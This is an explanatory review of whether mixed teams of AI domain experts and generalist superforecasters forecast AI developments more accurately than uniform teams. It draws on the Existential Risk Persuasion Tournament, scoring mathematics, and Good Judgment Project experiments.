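# Mixed Teams of Domain Experts and Generalist Forecasters on AI Questions

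## Experts, generalist forecasters and the ways to combine them

Forecasts about artificial intelligence come mostly from domain experts, who work on the technology or its economic and political effects, and generalist forecasters, who have a record of predicting well on many subjects but no special knowledge of AI. A ministry or grantmaker that wants a probability for some AI development has to choose whom to ask, and a popular suggestion is to have both groups work together. It is unclear whether such mixed teams predict AI developments better than teams of only experts or only generalists.

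In 2022, for example, nobody knew when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two days, and human experts grade their written proofs on a scale from 0 to 7. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

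Four people might have approached the question differently in 2022. A machine learning researcher would ask which training methods could produce valid proofs. Epoch AI reasoned this way, noting that large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) had produced some creative play in games and might or might not do the same for mathematics. An economist would look at what a laboratory stood to gain from a medal and how much computing it would pay for. A policy specialist would think about rules and institutions, such as whether the contest's organizers would agree to grade a machine's answers. A superforecaster, a generalist with a top record in forecasting tournaments, would probably start from how fast earlier milestones fell, count the contests left before the deadline, and read the question's wording carefully.

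Reading a question's exact wording matters. *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, covers only open-source systems, so a gold medal for a closed system would not settle it. At one point the median answer of its 286 forecasters was June 12, 2026. Someone who foresaw the technical progress exactly could still have gotten this question wrong by overlooking the word "open-source".

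### Who counts as an expert or a generalist

A domain expert, or specialist, is someone an organizer selects for knowledge of the field a question is about, usually on the strength of publications or work history. This status depends on the question, so a climate scientist is a domain expert on carbon capture but not on Olympiad proofs. A generalist forecaster is someone an organizer selects for forecasting skill across many subjects. The best-known generalists are the superforecasters, top performers from the Good Judgment Project (the research team that won a US intelligence forecasting tournament begun in 2011) or its successor company, Good Judgment Inc.

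Selecting people as experts or as generalist forecasters doesn't guarantee much about any individual. Some experts forecast badly, some generalists know a good deal about machine learning, and a few people would qualify as both.

The literature also uses the labels loosely. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the criteria for "superforecaster" vary between studies, and that recent ones apply the term to the combined prediction of several professional forecasters. It calls those professionals "forecasting experts", but they are generalists in the sense used above. The combined answer of ten of them is much harder to beat than the answer of any one.

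### Teams, pools and consultation

"Combining" experts and generalists can mean several things. In a mixed team, they exchange information and arguments before they forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) organized a small example when it brought together 22 generalists and domain experts to work through their disagreement about the danger AI poses to humanity. The group was unusual in that FRI picked its members because they disagreed.

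In a mixed pool, experts and generalists don't discuss their forecasts with one another. Someone collects the forecasts and combines them by a formula, such as the mean or the median. *Introducing LEAP* describes the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Averaging the expert and superforecaster answers would produce a mixed pool.

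If an expert answers 10% and a generalist 2%, their average has to lie between the two, but a conversation can move both forecasts outside that range. The expert might mention an unpublished result that raises both to 30%, or the generalist might point out a clause in the question that lowers both to 1%. A team can therefore gain more accuracy than a pool of separate forecasts, but it can also do worse if the more confident person is wrong and persuades the other.

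A superforecaster can also use expert knowledge without giving an expert a vote, by reading machine learning papers or telephoning a researcher with a question. This kind of consultation is easy to mistake for a mixed team. If well-read generalists do as well as mixed teams, then expert knowledge is valuable but experts need not sit on the panel, and publishing good technical summaries might achieve as much as recruiting busy scientists.

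### Keeping score, and against whom

The usual measure of accuracy on yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and one who is certain and wrong scores 1.

The Olympiad question can serve as an example. In a 2022 tournament, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, domain experts gave the eventual result a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Treated as yes-or-no forecasts, these come to:

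- Domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² ≈ 0.835
- Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² ≈ 0.955

Both scores are poor. If no system had reached gold, they would have been about 0.007 and 0.0005, and the superforecasters would have scored better. A single question is weak evidence of skill, so researchers average scores over many questions.

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. A forecaster who believes that the probability is p but states q can expect a score of (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term does not depend on q, and the first is smallest when q equals p, so exaggerating to look bold worsens the score on average.

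Squaring also affects how a mixed group's score compares with its members' scores. Averaging the two Olympiad forecasts into a mixed pool would give a forecast of 5.45% and a Brier score of about 0.894. The mean of the two separate scores is 0.895, so the pool would do better than its members' average by about 0.001, but clearly worse than the experts alone. With a squared score, an averaged forecast cannot score worse than its members do on average, and its improvement over that average equals the variance of their forecasts, here 0.0315² or about 0.001. This improvement occurs in any group whose members disagree, including a group made up only of experts or only of generalists.

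A claim that mixed groups do better means little without a stated comparison. A mixed group will almost always beat its average member. Beating the best uniform group is much harder, and is the comparison that matters to an organizer deciding whom to recruit, provided the organizer could have identified that group beforehand. The groups should also be similar in size. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* raised the same problem with its comparison of one language model's forecast to the median of a crowd of superforecasters, because only the crowd benefited from aggregation.

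A third possible comparison is with a simple trend line, which continues the recent rate of change and takes almost no effort to produce. If a panel is less accurate than the trend line, whether the panel was mixed is secondary. Individual participants in the 2022 tournament did not beat the trend line.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

That tournament, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), is the main source of evidence on how experts and superforecasters compare and interact on AI questions. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran it from June through October 2022. FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, which introduced the working paper on the results, says one aim was to encourage the two groups to share knowledge and debate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) later published a peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of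 existential risk*.

There were 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 of them experts. Some of FRI's own posts have these totals the wrong way round, including the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which has 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The working paper's breakdown of the experts by field settles the matter, since it adds up to 80:

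| Field | Experts |
|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 32 |
| Long-run risks to humanity in general | 15 |
| Biological risk | 12 |
| Nuclear risk | 12 |
| Climate | 9 |

Bridget Williams, writing with FRI about the biological questions, also reports 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, but she counts 14 biological experts instead of the working paper's 12. Only the 32 experts in the first row are domain experts in the strict sense on AI questions. Results for "all experts" on those questions also include climate and nuclear specialists.

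FRI recruited the superforecasters with Good Judgment Inc. According to Williams, they had either been named superforecasters in a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues or finished near the top of the company's later short-run tournaments. FRI advertised for experts and approached university departments, research laboratories and organizations that work on existential risk. Two analysts independently sorted the applicants by publication record and work history, and a third rater settled disagreements.

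The biological experts included eight graduate students and one professor, according to Williams, so "expert" here does not necessarily mean a leading figure in the field. The recruitment channels also favored people who already worried about catastrophe. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, whose members have long been interested in existential risk. Williams expects the biological experts to be more concerned about such risks than typical attendees of a global health security conference. The AI experts may well lean the same way, because they were recruited through similar channels.

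Many experts also left before the end. Of the 14 biological experts who completed the opening survey, 7 completed the closing one, compared with 73 of the 89 superforecasters. A commenter on FRI's announcement put dropout across the whole tournament at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, and suspected that taking part was a much stranger choice for an expert than for a hobbyist forecaster. Matt Clancy (2023) reports in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. They competed for accuracy prizes on the questions due in 2024 and 2030, and on some questions they also earned rewards for predicting their peers' answers.

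Clancy counts 59 questions in the tournament, while FRI refers to 172 in its later scoring. The totals probably differ because many questions asked for separate forecasts at several dates. One on engineered pathogens, for example, asked about 2030, 2050 and 2100. Participants could skip some questions (11 of the 14 biological questions were optional), and Williams cautions that only a handful of experts answered some questions.

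Several of the AI questions were about scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems: MATH for competition mathematics, MMLU for knowledge of academic subjects and QuALITY for understanding long texts. Others were about the Olympiad, the date of the first advanced AI, and whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The economic questions covered labor force participation in rich countries and the share of US output that comes from software and information services. None of the five expert categories is economics, so the XPT is poorly placed to measure what economists might add to forecasts of AI's effects on employment.

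Forecasts closed on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored the forecasts on them. Those questions also cover climate technology and weapons, so fewer than 38 bear on AI.

The design also left no uniform teams to serve as a control, because the organizers first grouped superforecasters and experts separately and then merged each superforecaster group with a group of experts. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned forecasters to mixed or uniform teams and given them AI questions, so the evidence for or against mixing is indirect.

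### Where opinion divides

One view favors mixing experts and generalists. The Astral Codex Ten post *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope behind the XPT that experts would supply the knowledge, superforecasters would supply the skill at prediction, and together they would converge on good answers. A second view would rely on skilled generalists and treat specialists as people to read or consult. Defenders of specialists reply that AI is technical and moves quickly, so habits that work for forecasting elections and wars may transfer badly. If one group has been clearly more accurate about AI so far, mixing in the other would make the forecasts worse. The case for mixed teams also depends on experts and generalists learning from each other. If months of discussion change nobody's forecast, an organizer could get the same result with less effort by pooling forecasts made separately.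 Composition may hardly matter once the forecasts are combined well, in which case an organizer would do better to focus on the formula for combining them than on whom to recruit.

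## The case for mixing experts and generalists

One argument for mixing experts and generalists is that they know different things, so they should talk to each other. Another is that they make partly different mistakes, which is a reason to average their forecasts even if they never meet.

### Different kinds of knowledge

An AI researcher knows about mechanisms, such as what a training method can do and why an earlier attempt failed. A generalist is more likely to know how often a given kind of event happens and how much confidence the evidence justifies. People can learn part of this skill quickly. Collins reports in *Better forecasting* that the Good Judgment Project gave its forecasters less than an hour of training a year. One version taught them to use reference classes (sets of comparable past cases) and base rates (how often the event occurred in those cases), and to watch for common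 biases in their thinking.

Suppose a laboratory promises to release a model by December. A researcher might have heard that a large training run went badly, and a generalist might have counted how many earlier deadlines the laboratory missed. Someone with both pieces of information should probably doubt the December date more than either of them does.

Base rates help less when nothing similar has happened before, a point Astral Codex Ten makes about the XPT. The post estimates that the record of past plagues suggests roughly a 20% chance of a major natural pandemic by 2100. The experts answered 8% and the superforecasters 4%, and the post considers both reasonable given modern medicine. The serious disagreements were about engineered pandemics, global nuclear war and AI. Still, many AI questions have some history. Nobody has a base rate for the arrival of human-level AI, but there are several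 years of data on benchmark scores and training costs.

Sometimes one person knows the fact that settles a question. *Modularity and composite diversity affect the collective gathering of information online* (Pescetelli, Rutherford and Rahwan, 2021) describes a hypothetical in which scientists are asked whether *Variola major* will become more life-threatening than the coronavirus before 2030. Most would have to guess, but a virologist would know that *Variola major* causes smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared eradicated in 1980.

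If one scientist in twenty is a virologist (an invented figure), a random group of 5 has a 23% chance of including one, and a random group of 25 has a 72% chance. An organizer who deliberately recruits a virologist doesn't need a large group. However, the virologist's knowledge has little effect if the group's forecasts are just averaged. If 24 people answer 30% and the virologist answers 0%, the mean is 28.8%. In a team, the virologist can tell the others what the name means.

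### Page's identity

The argument from different mistakes starts with an equation, which also explains why the average of the two Olympiad forecasts scored slightly better than they did on average. Page (2016), in *Diversity Bonuses*, puts it in words as "Crowd Error = Average Error - Diversity". If c is the mean of n forecasts, sᵢ is the forecast of person i, and θ is the true value, then:

(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − c)²

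The left side is the crowd's squared error. The first term on the right is the members' average squared error, and the second is the variance of their forecasts. The equation follows from writing each person's error as (sᵢ − c) + (c − θ), squaring it, and averaging over everyone. The cross term disappears because deviations from a mean add up to zero.

For example, suppose four people forecast an AI model's score on a test. Two experts say 60 and 70, two generalists say 40 and 50, and the model scores 52. The mean forecast is 55, so the crowd's squared error is 9. The individual squared errors are 64, 324, 144 and 4, which average 134. The variance of the forecasts is 125, and 134 − 125 = 9. The crowd's squared error is far below the individual average, though the generalist who said 50 did better than the crowd.

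The identity gives an organizer a reason to mix experts and generalists when it is unclear which group is better. If each group's combined forecast counts as one member of a crowd, pooling the two is at least as good as picking one by coin toss. This argument weakens as evidence grows that one group is more accurate.

A more diverse crowd can have a larger error. Reia and Fontanari (2020), in *Wisdom of crowds*, point out that diversity and average error can't vary independently. If the second expert above had said 90 instead of 70, diversity would have risen from 125 to 350, but average error would have risen from 134 to 414 and the crowd's squared error from 9 to 64.

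*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), a critique of Page's work, also stresses that ability and diversity play unequal roles in the identity. If the average error falls to zero, the crowd's error must too, but raising diversity doesn't necessarily reduce the crowd's error.

Reia and Fontanari also studied real forecasts from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's Survey of Professional Forecasters. Their main data were forecasts of nominal US output from 1968 to 2019, with about 37 economists per survey. The economists' mean forecast tended to have larger errors when they disagreed more. Across almost 10,000 sets of forecasts for several economic indicators, the mean beat every individual less than 2% of the time and most individuals less than 70% of the time.

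These results are a good reason to be less enthusiastic about crowds, but they are weaker evidence about mixing experts with generalists. Some quarters are harder to predict than others, and in a hard quarter economists will probably disagree more and miss by more. Reia and Fontanari separated short-range from long-range forecasts, which only partly controls for this. They also didn't compare a varied panel with a uniform one on the same question. Economists are a uniform group on economic questions, and they may often miss in the same direction because they rely on the same data and similar models.

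### What partly independent errors are worth

Page also gives a formula for a crowd's expected squared error. It is B² + Var/n + ((n − 1)/n) × Cov, where B is the crowd's bias, Var is the average variance of individual errors, and Cov is the average covariance between two people's errors. Adding people shrinks the Var/n term toward zero but does not remove the bias or most of the covariance.

To see what mixing could add, assume for now that nobody is biased and that every individual's error has a variance of 1. Let r be the correlation between the errors of two people in the same group, and s the correlation between an expert's error and a generalist's. For a uniform group of n people, the expected squared error of the mean is:

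1/n + (1 − 1/n)r

In a group that is half experts and half generalists, each person has n/2 − 1 colleagues of the same kind and n/2 of the other kind. The expected squared error is then:

1/n + (1/2 − 1/n)r + s/2

The table below uses r = 0.6 and s = 0.3. Both values are illustrative, as are all the other inputs to the calculations in this section.

| People | Uniform group | Half experts, half generalists |
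|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.45 |

The gain from mixing is the difference between the two formulas, (r − s)/2, or 0.15 here, whatever the size of the group. With these numbers, two experts and two generalists do better than a hundred experts. This is the strongest form of the statistical case, because it suggests that an organizer who already has several experts would gain little from recruiting more.

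The gain depends entirely on the gap between r and s, so there would be none if the two were equal. With s at 0.5, the mixed group of ten would score 0.59, not much better than 0.64. Error correlation is also the usual measure of diversity in research on combining forecasts, according to *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than fifty years of that work. The review suggests increasing diversity by using different types of forecasting method or different sources of information. Experts and generalists might differ in both.

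However, good generalists read a lot, and a superforecaster who has read the same papers as the experts may share their blind spots. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) estimated how much information 100 Good Judgment Project forecasters had and how much of it they shared. The sample included 36 people who worked alone, 33 members of ordinary teams and 31 superforecasters. The superforecasters generally had more information than the people working alone, so their information overlapped more with everyone else's. None of the three groups consisted of domain experts, so the study doesn't provide a value for s. But it suggests that the generalists an organizer would most like to recruit may be less independent than casual news readers.

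*Forecasting* (2020), another large review, warns that diversity improves averaged forecasts of quantities but can hurt averaged probabilities on yes-or-no questions. One likely reason is that averaging ignores how separate pieces of evidence add up. If an expert and a generalist each reach 80% for unrelated reasons, their combined evidence may warrant 90%, but their mean is still 80%. Page's identity still holds, but averaging loses some of the benefit of mixing, which a different formula for combining the forecasts might recover.

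### When adding generalists makes the forecast worse

So far the calculation has assumed that nobody is biased. Suppose an organizer has five unbiased experts, whose mean has an expected squared error of 1/5 + (4/5)(0.6) = 0.68. The organizer considers adding five generalists who all lean in the same direction by an amount b, measured in standard deviations of an individual's error. The generalists make up half of the new group, so its mean has a bias of b/2, and the expected squared error is:

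0.49 + b²/4

This is less than 0.68 only if b is below about 0.87. If the alternative is to recruit five more unbiased experts, the threshold falls to about 0.77, because ten such experts would score 0.64. So when the experts are unbiased, generalists can be noticeably biased and still help, because averaging halves the generalists' bias and their errors are partly independent of the experts' errors.

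It is much less forgiving when both groups already lean the same way. Suppose everyone has a bias of 1 in the same direction, and the generalists have an extra bias of b on top of it. The five experts alone would now have an expected squared error of 0.68 + 1 = 1.68. For the mixed group it would be:

0.49 + (1 + b/2)² = 1.49 + b + b²/4

Now the generalists help only if b is below about 0.18. Squaring penalizes an extra error more when the forecast is already off, so a small additional bias offsets the whole gain from independence. But generalists who lean the opposite way would help a great deal. If the experts have a bias of 1 and the generalists a bias of −1, the biases cancel and the mixed group is back to 0.49.

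If experts and generalists usually erred in the same direction on AI questions, that would undermine much of the statistical case for mixing them. Both groups did so on the Olympiad question, with the superforecasters further off, but a single question can't establish a bias.

Even experts can share a large bias. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed specialists in modeling infectious disease 13 times between February and May 2020 and gave each specialist's forecast equal weight. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* gives the results of the March 16–17 survey, which 18 experts completed. Their combined 80% interval for reported US cases by March 22 was 7,061 to 24,180, and the actual number was 33,404. For March 29 the interval was 10,500 to 81,500, and the actual number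 was 139,061. More experts with the same outlook would not have corrected the underestimate, and generalists would have helped only if they had expected faster growth.

Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues (2015) studied this trade-off mathematically, allowing for biased members, and showed that in large groups diversity trades off linearly with accuracy. In principle, a less accurate person can be worth including if their judgments differ enough from those of the other members. But the required difference may be large, and *Forecast combinations* cautions that including inaccurate forecasts makes a combination worse.

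### How the best mix depends on group size

An even split between experts and generalists is rarely best. *Optimal Forecasting Groups* (Lamberson and Page, 2012) derives the mix of forecaster types that makes a group's mean forecast most accurate. In its model, forecasters of the same type are equally accurate on average, and their errors covary more with each other than with the errors of other types. The more accurate type should be the majority in a small group, but a large group should consist mostly of the type whose members' errors covary least with each other, even if those members are individually less accurate.

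Averaging forecasts across a large group removes most of each person's individual noise but not the errors that members share. Suppose, for illustration, that no one is biased and that experts' errors have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.6 with each other. Generalists are less accurate, with an error variance of 1.5, but their errors have a covariance of only 0.4 with each other. The covariance between an expert's error and a generalist's is 0.3.

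| Group size | Best composition | Expected squared error | Same number of experts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 experts, 1 generalist | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 2 experts, 3 generalists | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 3 experts, 7 generalists | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 26 experts, 74 generalists | 0.38 | 0.60 |

If an organizer can ask only one person, that person should be an expert. In a group of ten, generalists should outnumber experts by more than two to one. Experts are still useful in a large group, since a hundred generalists alone would score 0.41. If the generalists' errors covaried more than the experts' errors, large groups would consist mostly of experts instead.

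For AI questions, it isn't obvious which group's errors covary more. Researchers read the same papers and may share an enthusiasm for their field. Superforecasters have often had similar training and may start from the same base rate. To use the model, an organizer has to estimate these covariances from past questions, and a handful will not be enough.

Lamberson and Page also assume that the group wants only to be accurate. Heidari, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Informational Diversity and Affinity Bias in Team Growth Dynamics*, extended the model to teams whose members dislike disagreement. Such a team minimizes a weighted sum:

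λ × disagreement + (1 − λ) × prediction error

Candidates arrive one at a time, and the team accepts each one only if adding them lowers the sum. Heidari and colleagues found that for any weight λ on disagreement between 0 and 1, teams get stuck before they reach the most accurate composition. Some move away from it, as the majority adds more people like itself to outweigh the minority. Their main example uses a λ of 0.025, so even a slight dislike of disagreement can have this effect.

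That illustration also gives the majority extra influence. It weights a subgroup of m people by m⁵ instead of m, which brings the team's decision close to majority rule. In a team of six experts and four generalists, the experts would have about 88% of the influence instead of 60%. A mixed team can therefore forecast almost as if it were uniform. This is theory, and real teams may behave better. But if the model is roughly right, an organizer should fix the proportions at the start instead of letting the team choose its own recruits.

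### Experiments outside AI

Pescetelli and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that randomly varied the composition of forecasting groups. They surveyed 193 people on 29 traits, including demographics, work, politics, friends and thinking style. They then assigned the half of the sample closest to the middle on these traits to work with either the most similar or the most different of the other participants. Groups had about 5 or about 25 members.

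Each group answered eight geopolitical questions from a US government forecasting tournament. Participants guessed privately and then searched the web. They then discussed the question in a chat, agreed on a joint forecast and gave a final private one. The table shows estimated Brier scores for the combined final forecasts. The scores are on a scale from 0 to 2, so they are twice what they would be on the scale from 0 to 1.

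| | Similar members | Dissimilar members |
|---|---|---|
| One group of about 25 | 0.160 | 0.091 |
| Several groups of about 5, combined | 0.070 | 0.101 |

Diversity was associated with 43% lower error in the large groups and 45% higher error in the small ones. The most accurate arrangement was several small groups of similar people.

These numbers are weak evidence because there was only one large group of each kind, so a single persuasive or confused participant could account for much of the difference. Neither the effect of diversity nor its dependence on group size remained statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard when researchers run many tests. The researchers also hadn't predicted the direction of the group-size effect. The preprint, *Multi-trait diversity of online groups improves geo-political forecasting accuracy*, lists the eight questions,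 and only one of the events happened: the Hungarian governing parties won at least 133 seats in parliament.

The traits in the experiment also captured mostly cultural and political differences rather than expertise, and the researchers deliberately chose questions that participants were unlikely to know much about, such as whether Afghanistan would convene a Loya Jirga (a grand assembly). They suggested that a large, diverse group is more likely to include someone who happens to know the answer, as in the smallpox example. But they acknowledged that this doesn't explain the harm in small groups, or why differences emerged mainly after people had searched and talked.

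One exploratory analysis bears on the assumption that different people make different errors. Before anyone searched the web, the forecasts of people with dissimilar traits were about as correlated as those of similar people. Afterward, the forecasts of dissimilar people were less correlated (r = −0.39 between distance in traits and correlation of forecasts). The researchers called for a replication. If the result holds up, the independence came from what people found and read rather than from their traits. Experts and generalists who rely on the same few sources might then have less independent errors than their backgrounds suggest.

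Discussion also seems to have helped. The estimated error of individual forecasts was 0.219 at first and 0.235 after the web search, but fell to 0.149 after the chat. The error was 0.117 for the forecasts that groups had to agree on. This favors teams over pools, at least among people with little prior knowledge and little time.

Demographic diversity on its own may not improve accuracy much. University of Michigan's *Diversity only marginally boosts accuracy of group's predictions* describes a study with nine judgment tasks, including forecasts of football scores and votes for presidential candidates. Researchers formed similar and diverse crowds of eight people and averaged each crowd's estimates. The diverse crowds were sometimes more accurate, but usually by a small margin. As in the previous experiment, the researchers did not vary how much the members knew about the subject.

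The closest match to the groups an organizer would recruit for AI questions comes from a project on COVID-19 vaccines. In 2020 Thomas McAndrew, a public health researcher at Lehigh University, and his colleagues asked experts and trained forecasters to predict when US regulators would approve a vaccine, how effective it would be and when 100 million doses would be available. They then combined the answers into a consensus. *A consensus of probabilistic predictions by experts and trained forecasters* (2020), a summary of a talk on the project, reports that 9 infectious disease experts and 11 trained forecasters took part.

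Participants could comment on the questions, but few did. McAndrew counted 56 comments over four rounds, 19 by experts and 37 by trained forecasters. Only 5 were made in the last round. With so little discussion, the panel was much closer to a mixed pool than to a mixed team.

In McAndrew (2020), a conference presentation, the researchers judged the consensus forecasts of approval dates to be reasonable. The consensus forecast was also that manufacturers could produce 100 million doses in as little as 18 weeks. This shows that an organizer can assemble such a panel quickly and get usable answers before much data exists. But everyone was on the same panel, with no experts-only or forecasters-only panel of the same size for comparison, so the reasonable forecasts can't be credited to the mixture.

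In a larger project that followed in 2021, McAndrew, Codi and colleagues (*Chimeric forecasting*, 2022) invited 16 experts to forecast on Metaculus alongside its regular users. They also collected separate forecasts from users of Good Judgment Open, a public site where anyone can forecast. Participants predicted weekly US cases and deaths in monthly surveys, from January to June on Metaculus and from February to June on Good Judgment Open. They made more than 3,000 original and revised predictions, which the researchers then combined with computer models of the epidemic.

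The study set out to compare combined forecasts from people and models with combined forecasts from models alone, on six forecasts of cases and six of deaths. It didn't vary the proportion of experts to generalists. Generalists probably supplied most of the human forecasts, because the study invited only 16 experts but was open to every user of two forecasting sites.

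## The case for relying on skilled generalists

An organizer could go further than McAndrew did and leave experts off the panel altogether. People who favor this think forecasting is a general skill, which someone who predicts elections well can also apply to semiconductor exports. Generalists would still read what specialists publish. In *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, Kokotajlo (2019) writes that Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who ran the project with Barbara Mellers, divides the work between "hedgehogs" and "foxes". Hedgehogs, who know one big thing, build detailed causal models. Foxes, who draw on many ideas, compare those models and turn them into forecasts.

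Generalists also have practical advantages. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run the research consultancy Arb, point out in the Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) that anyone can check a forecaster's public record in seconds, while picking out the best expert in a field is hard. An organizer may therefore be choosing between the best forecaster and an average expert. They add that professional obligations prevent some experts from saying what they believe, and this could easily be true of an AI company's employees. Experts also have less time to make and update forecasts.

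### Evidence for a general skill

The main evidence comes from the first two years of the Good Judgment Project's tournament. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran the tournament and chose the questions. Forecasters predicted, for example, whether North Korea would test a nuclear device in the first quarter of 2012 and whether Moody's would downgrade Greek government debt by the end of November 2011.

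Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, studied 743 people who took part in both years and made at least 30 predictions. Together they made more than 150,000 forecasts on 199 events. The researchers ranked them after the first 25 questions had closed, when the average participant had attempted only 15. Over the remaining 174 questions, the 100 top-ranked forecasters stayed ahead of the 100 lowest-ranked by slightly more than half a standard deviation on average. A gap that lasted this long would be very unlikely if accuracy were mostly luck.

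People who forecast well for one region also tended to forecast well for others, and the same was true across question formats and time spans. A single underlying factor explained much of the variation. The researchers left the project's elite teams out of the analysis, so this consistency doesn't come from top forecasters working together. Some of it may come from the experiment itself, because most people who worked in an ordinary team in the first year stayed in one for the second.

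These results are good evidence of a general skill within world politics and economics, but weaker evidence that someone who is accurate about Greek debt will also be accurate about benchmark scores.

Participants who knew more about current affairs also tended to forecast more accurately. Scores on true-or-false tests of this knowledge had a correlation of about 0.2 with accuracy, almost the same as for intelligence tests. This probably understates the value of knowledge, because the participants were a narrow, well-informed group who answered around 80% of the questions correctly. The tests covered world affairs in general, so they don't show how a specialist in, say, North Korean weapons would have done on the North Korean question.

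### The experiments with training and teams

The project also ran randomized experiments, which Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*. The project recruited people through professional societies, research centers, alumni associations and science blogs, and required a bachelor's degree. Almost two-thirds had some postgraduate training, so these "ordinary" forecasters were far from representative of the public.

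In the first year, 2,246 people started the tournament. The project randomly assigned them to one of three kinds of training: none, a module on imagining scenarios, or a module on probability. It also randomly assigned them to one of four ways of working:

- alone
- alone, but with a view of how other people's forecasts were distributed
- in a team of up to 25 people who communicated through a website
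- in a prediction market, where participants trade on the outcomes of events

Both kinds of training improved accuracy, and the probability module helped more. Team members were more accurate than people who could only see others' forecasts, who were more accurate than people who worked alone. So part of the benefit of working in a team seems to come just from seeing other people's forecasts, and discussion adds to it.

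The second year again included probability training and teams of up to 15 members, and added elite teams. The table gives average Brier scores, on a scale from 0 to 2, for forecasts made at different points while a question was open.

| Second-year condition | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
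| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Elite team | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Among trained forecasters, team members' scores (lower is better) were about 5% lower than those of people working alone in the first week, 22% lower in the middle and 33% lower in the last week. This pattern makes sense if teams help mainly by passing on news as it arrives. But the comparison is rough, because participants chose which questions to answer and some were easier than others.

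Sources disagree about the overall benefit of working in teams. Medical Xpress' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds* (2015), a press release from the American Psychological Association, puts it at about 10%. Kokotajlo cites 23% from Tetlock's book on superforecasting. He also quotes Tetlock's estimate that ordinary teams beat "the wisdom of the crowd" by about 10%. This last comparison is the most useful for an organizer because it suggests that teams gain something beyond the benefit of averaging separate forecasts.

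Team members shared news articles, explained their reasoning and challenged each other's. The project taught them how to criticize constructively and hold each other to high standards of evidence. Each member submitted a separate forecast, so they didn't have to agree on an answer. Medical Xpress quotes Mellers as saying that these forecasts could be anonymous and that teamwork that "protects dissent" is underused in intelligence work.

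Team members also updated more often than people working alone, making 1.6 predictions per question in the second year compared with 1.4. More frequent updating explains only part of their advantage, because Mellers, Ungar and colleagues still found a benefit from teams after controlling for when people forecast and how often they revised.

Teams did not always win. One question was whether government forces would be involved in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without an incident. On December 11, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44, the same as if they had answered 15% throughout. Untrained people working alone did better, at 1.31, the same as if they had answered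 19%. The teams may have been unlucky, but people who follow the same sensible procedure could also all be caught out by the same surprise.

### Selecting good forecasters and putting them together

The project put the 60 top performers of its first year, five from each experimental condition, into five elite teams of 12. These were the original superforecasters. They stayed well ahead of everyone else in the second year, whereas forecasters who had merely been lucky would have fallen back toward the average.

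Superforecasters also worked much harder than members of ordinary teams. They made 7.8 predictions per question, about five times as many, and answered 95 questions on average instead of 61. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, they were more likely than other participants to share relevant news with their teammates and ask them questions.

The superforecasters' success has at least two possible causes. The project selected people who were already good, and it then gave them unusually capable and active colleagues. If selection explained everything, the same people would forecast equally well working separately, whereas there would be little reason to spend a year identifying talent if the teams explained everything. Mellers and colleagues (2015), in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, conclude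 that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

In *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018) tried to isolate the effect of joining an elite team. Forecasters were invited if they had answered at least 45 questions in the first year and scored in the top 2% of their condition. Those just above the cutoff were barely better than those just below it, so any jump in second-year accuracy at the cutoff is likely to come from the invitation rather than from a difference in ability. This approach, called a regression discontinuity design, comes close to a randomized experiment for people near the cutoff.

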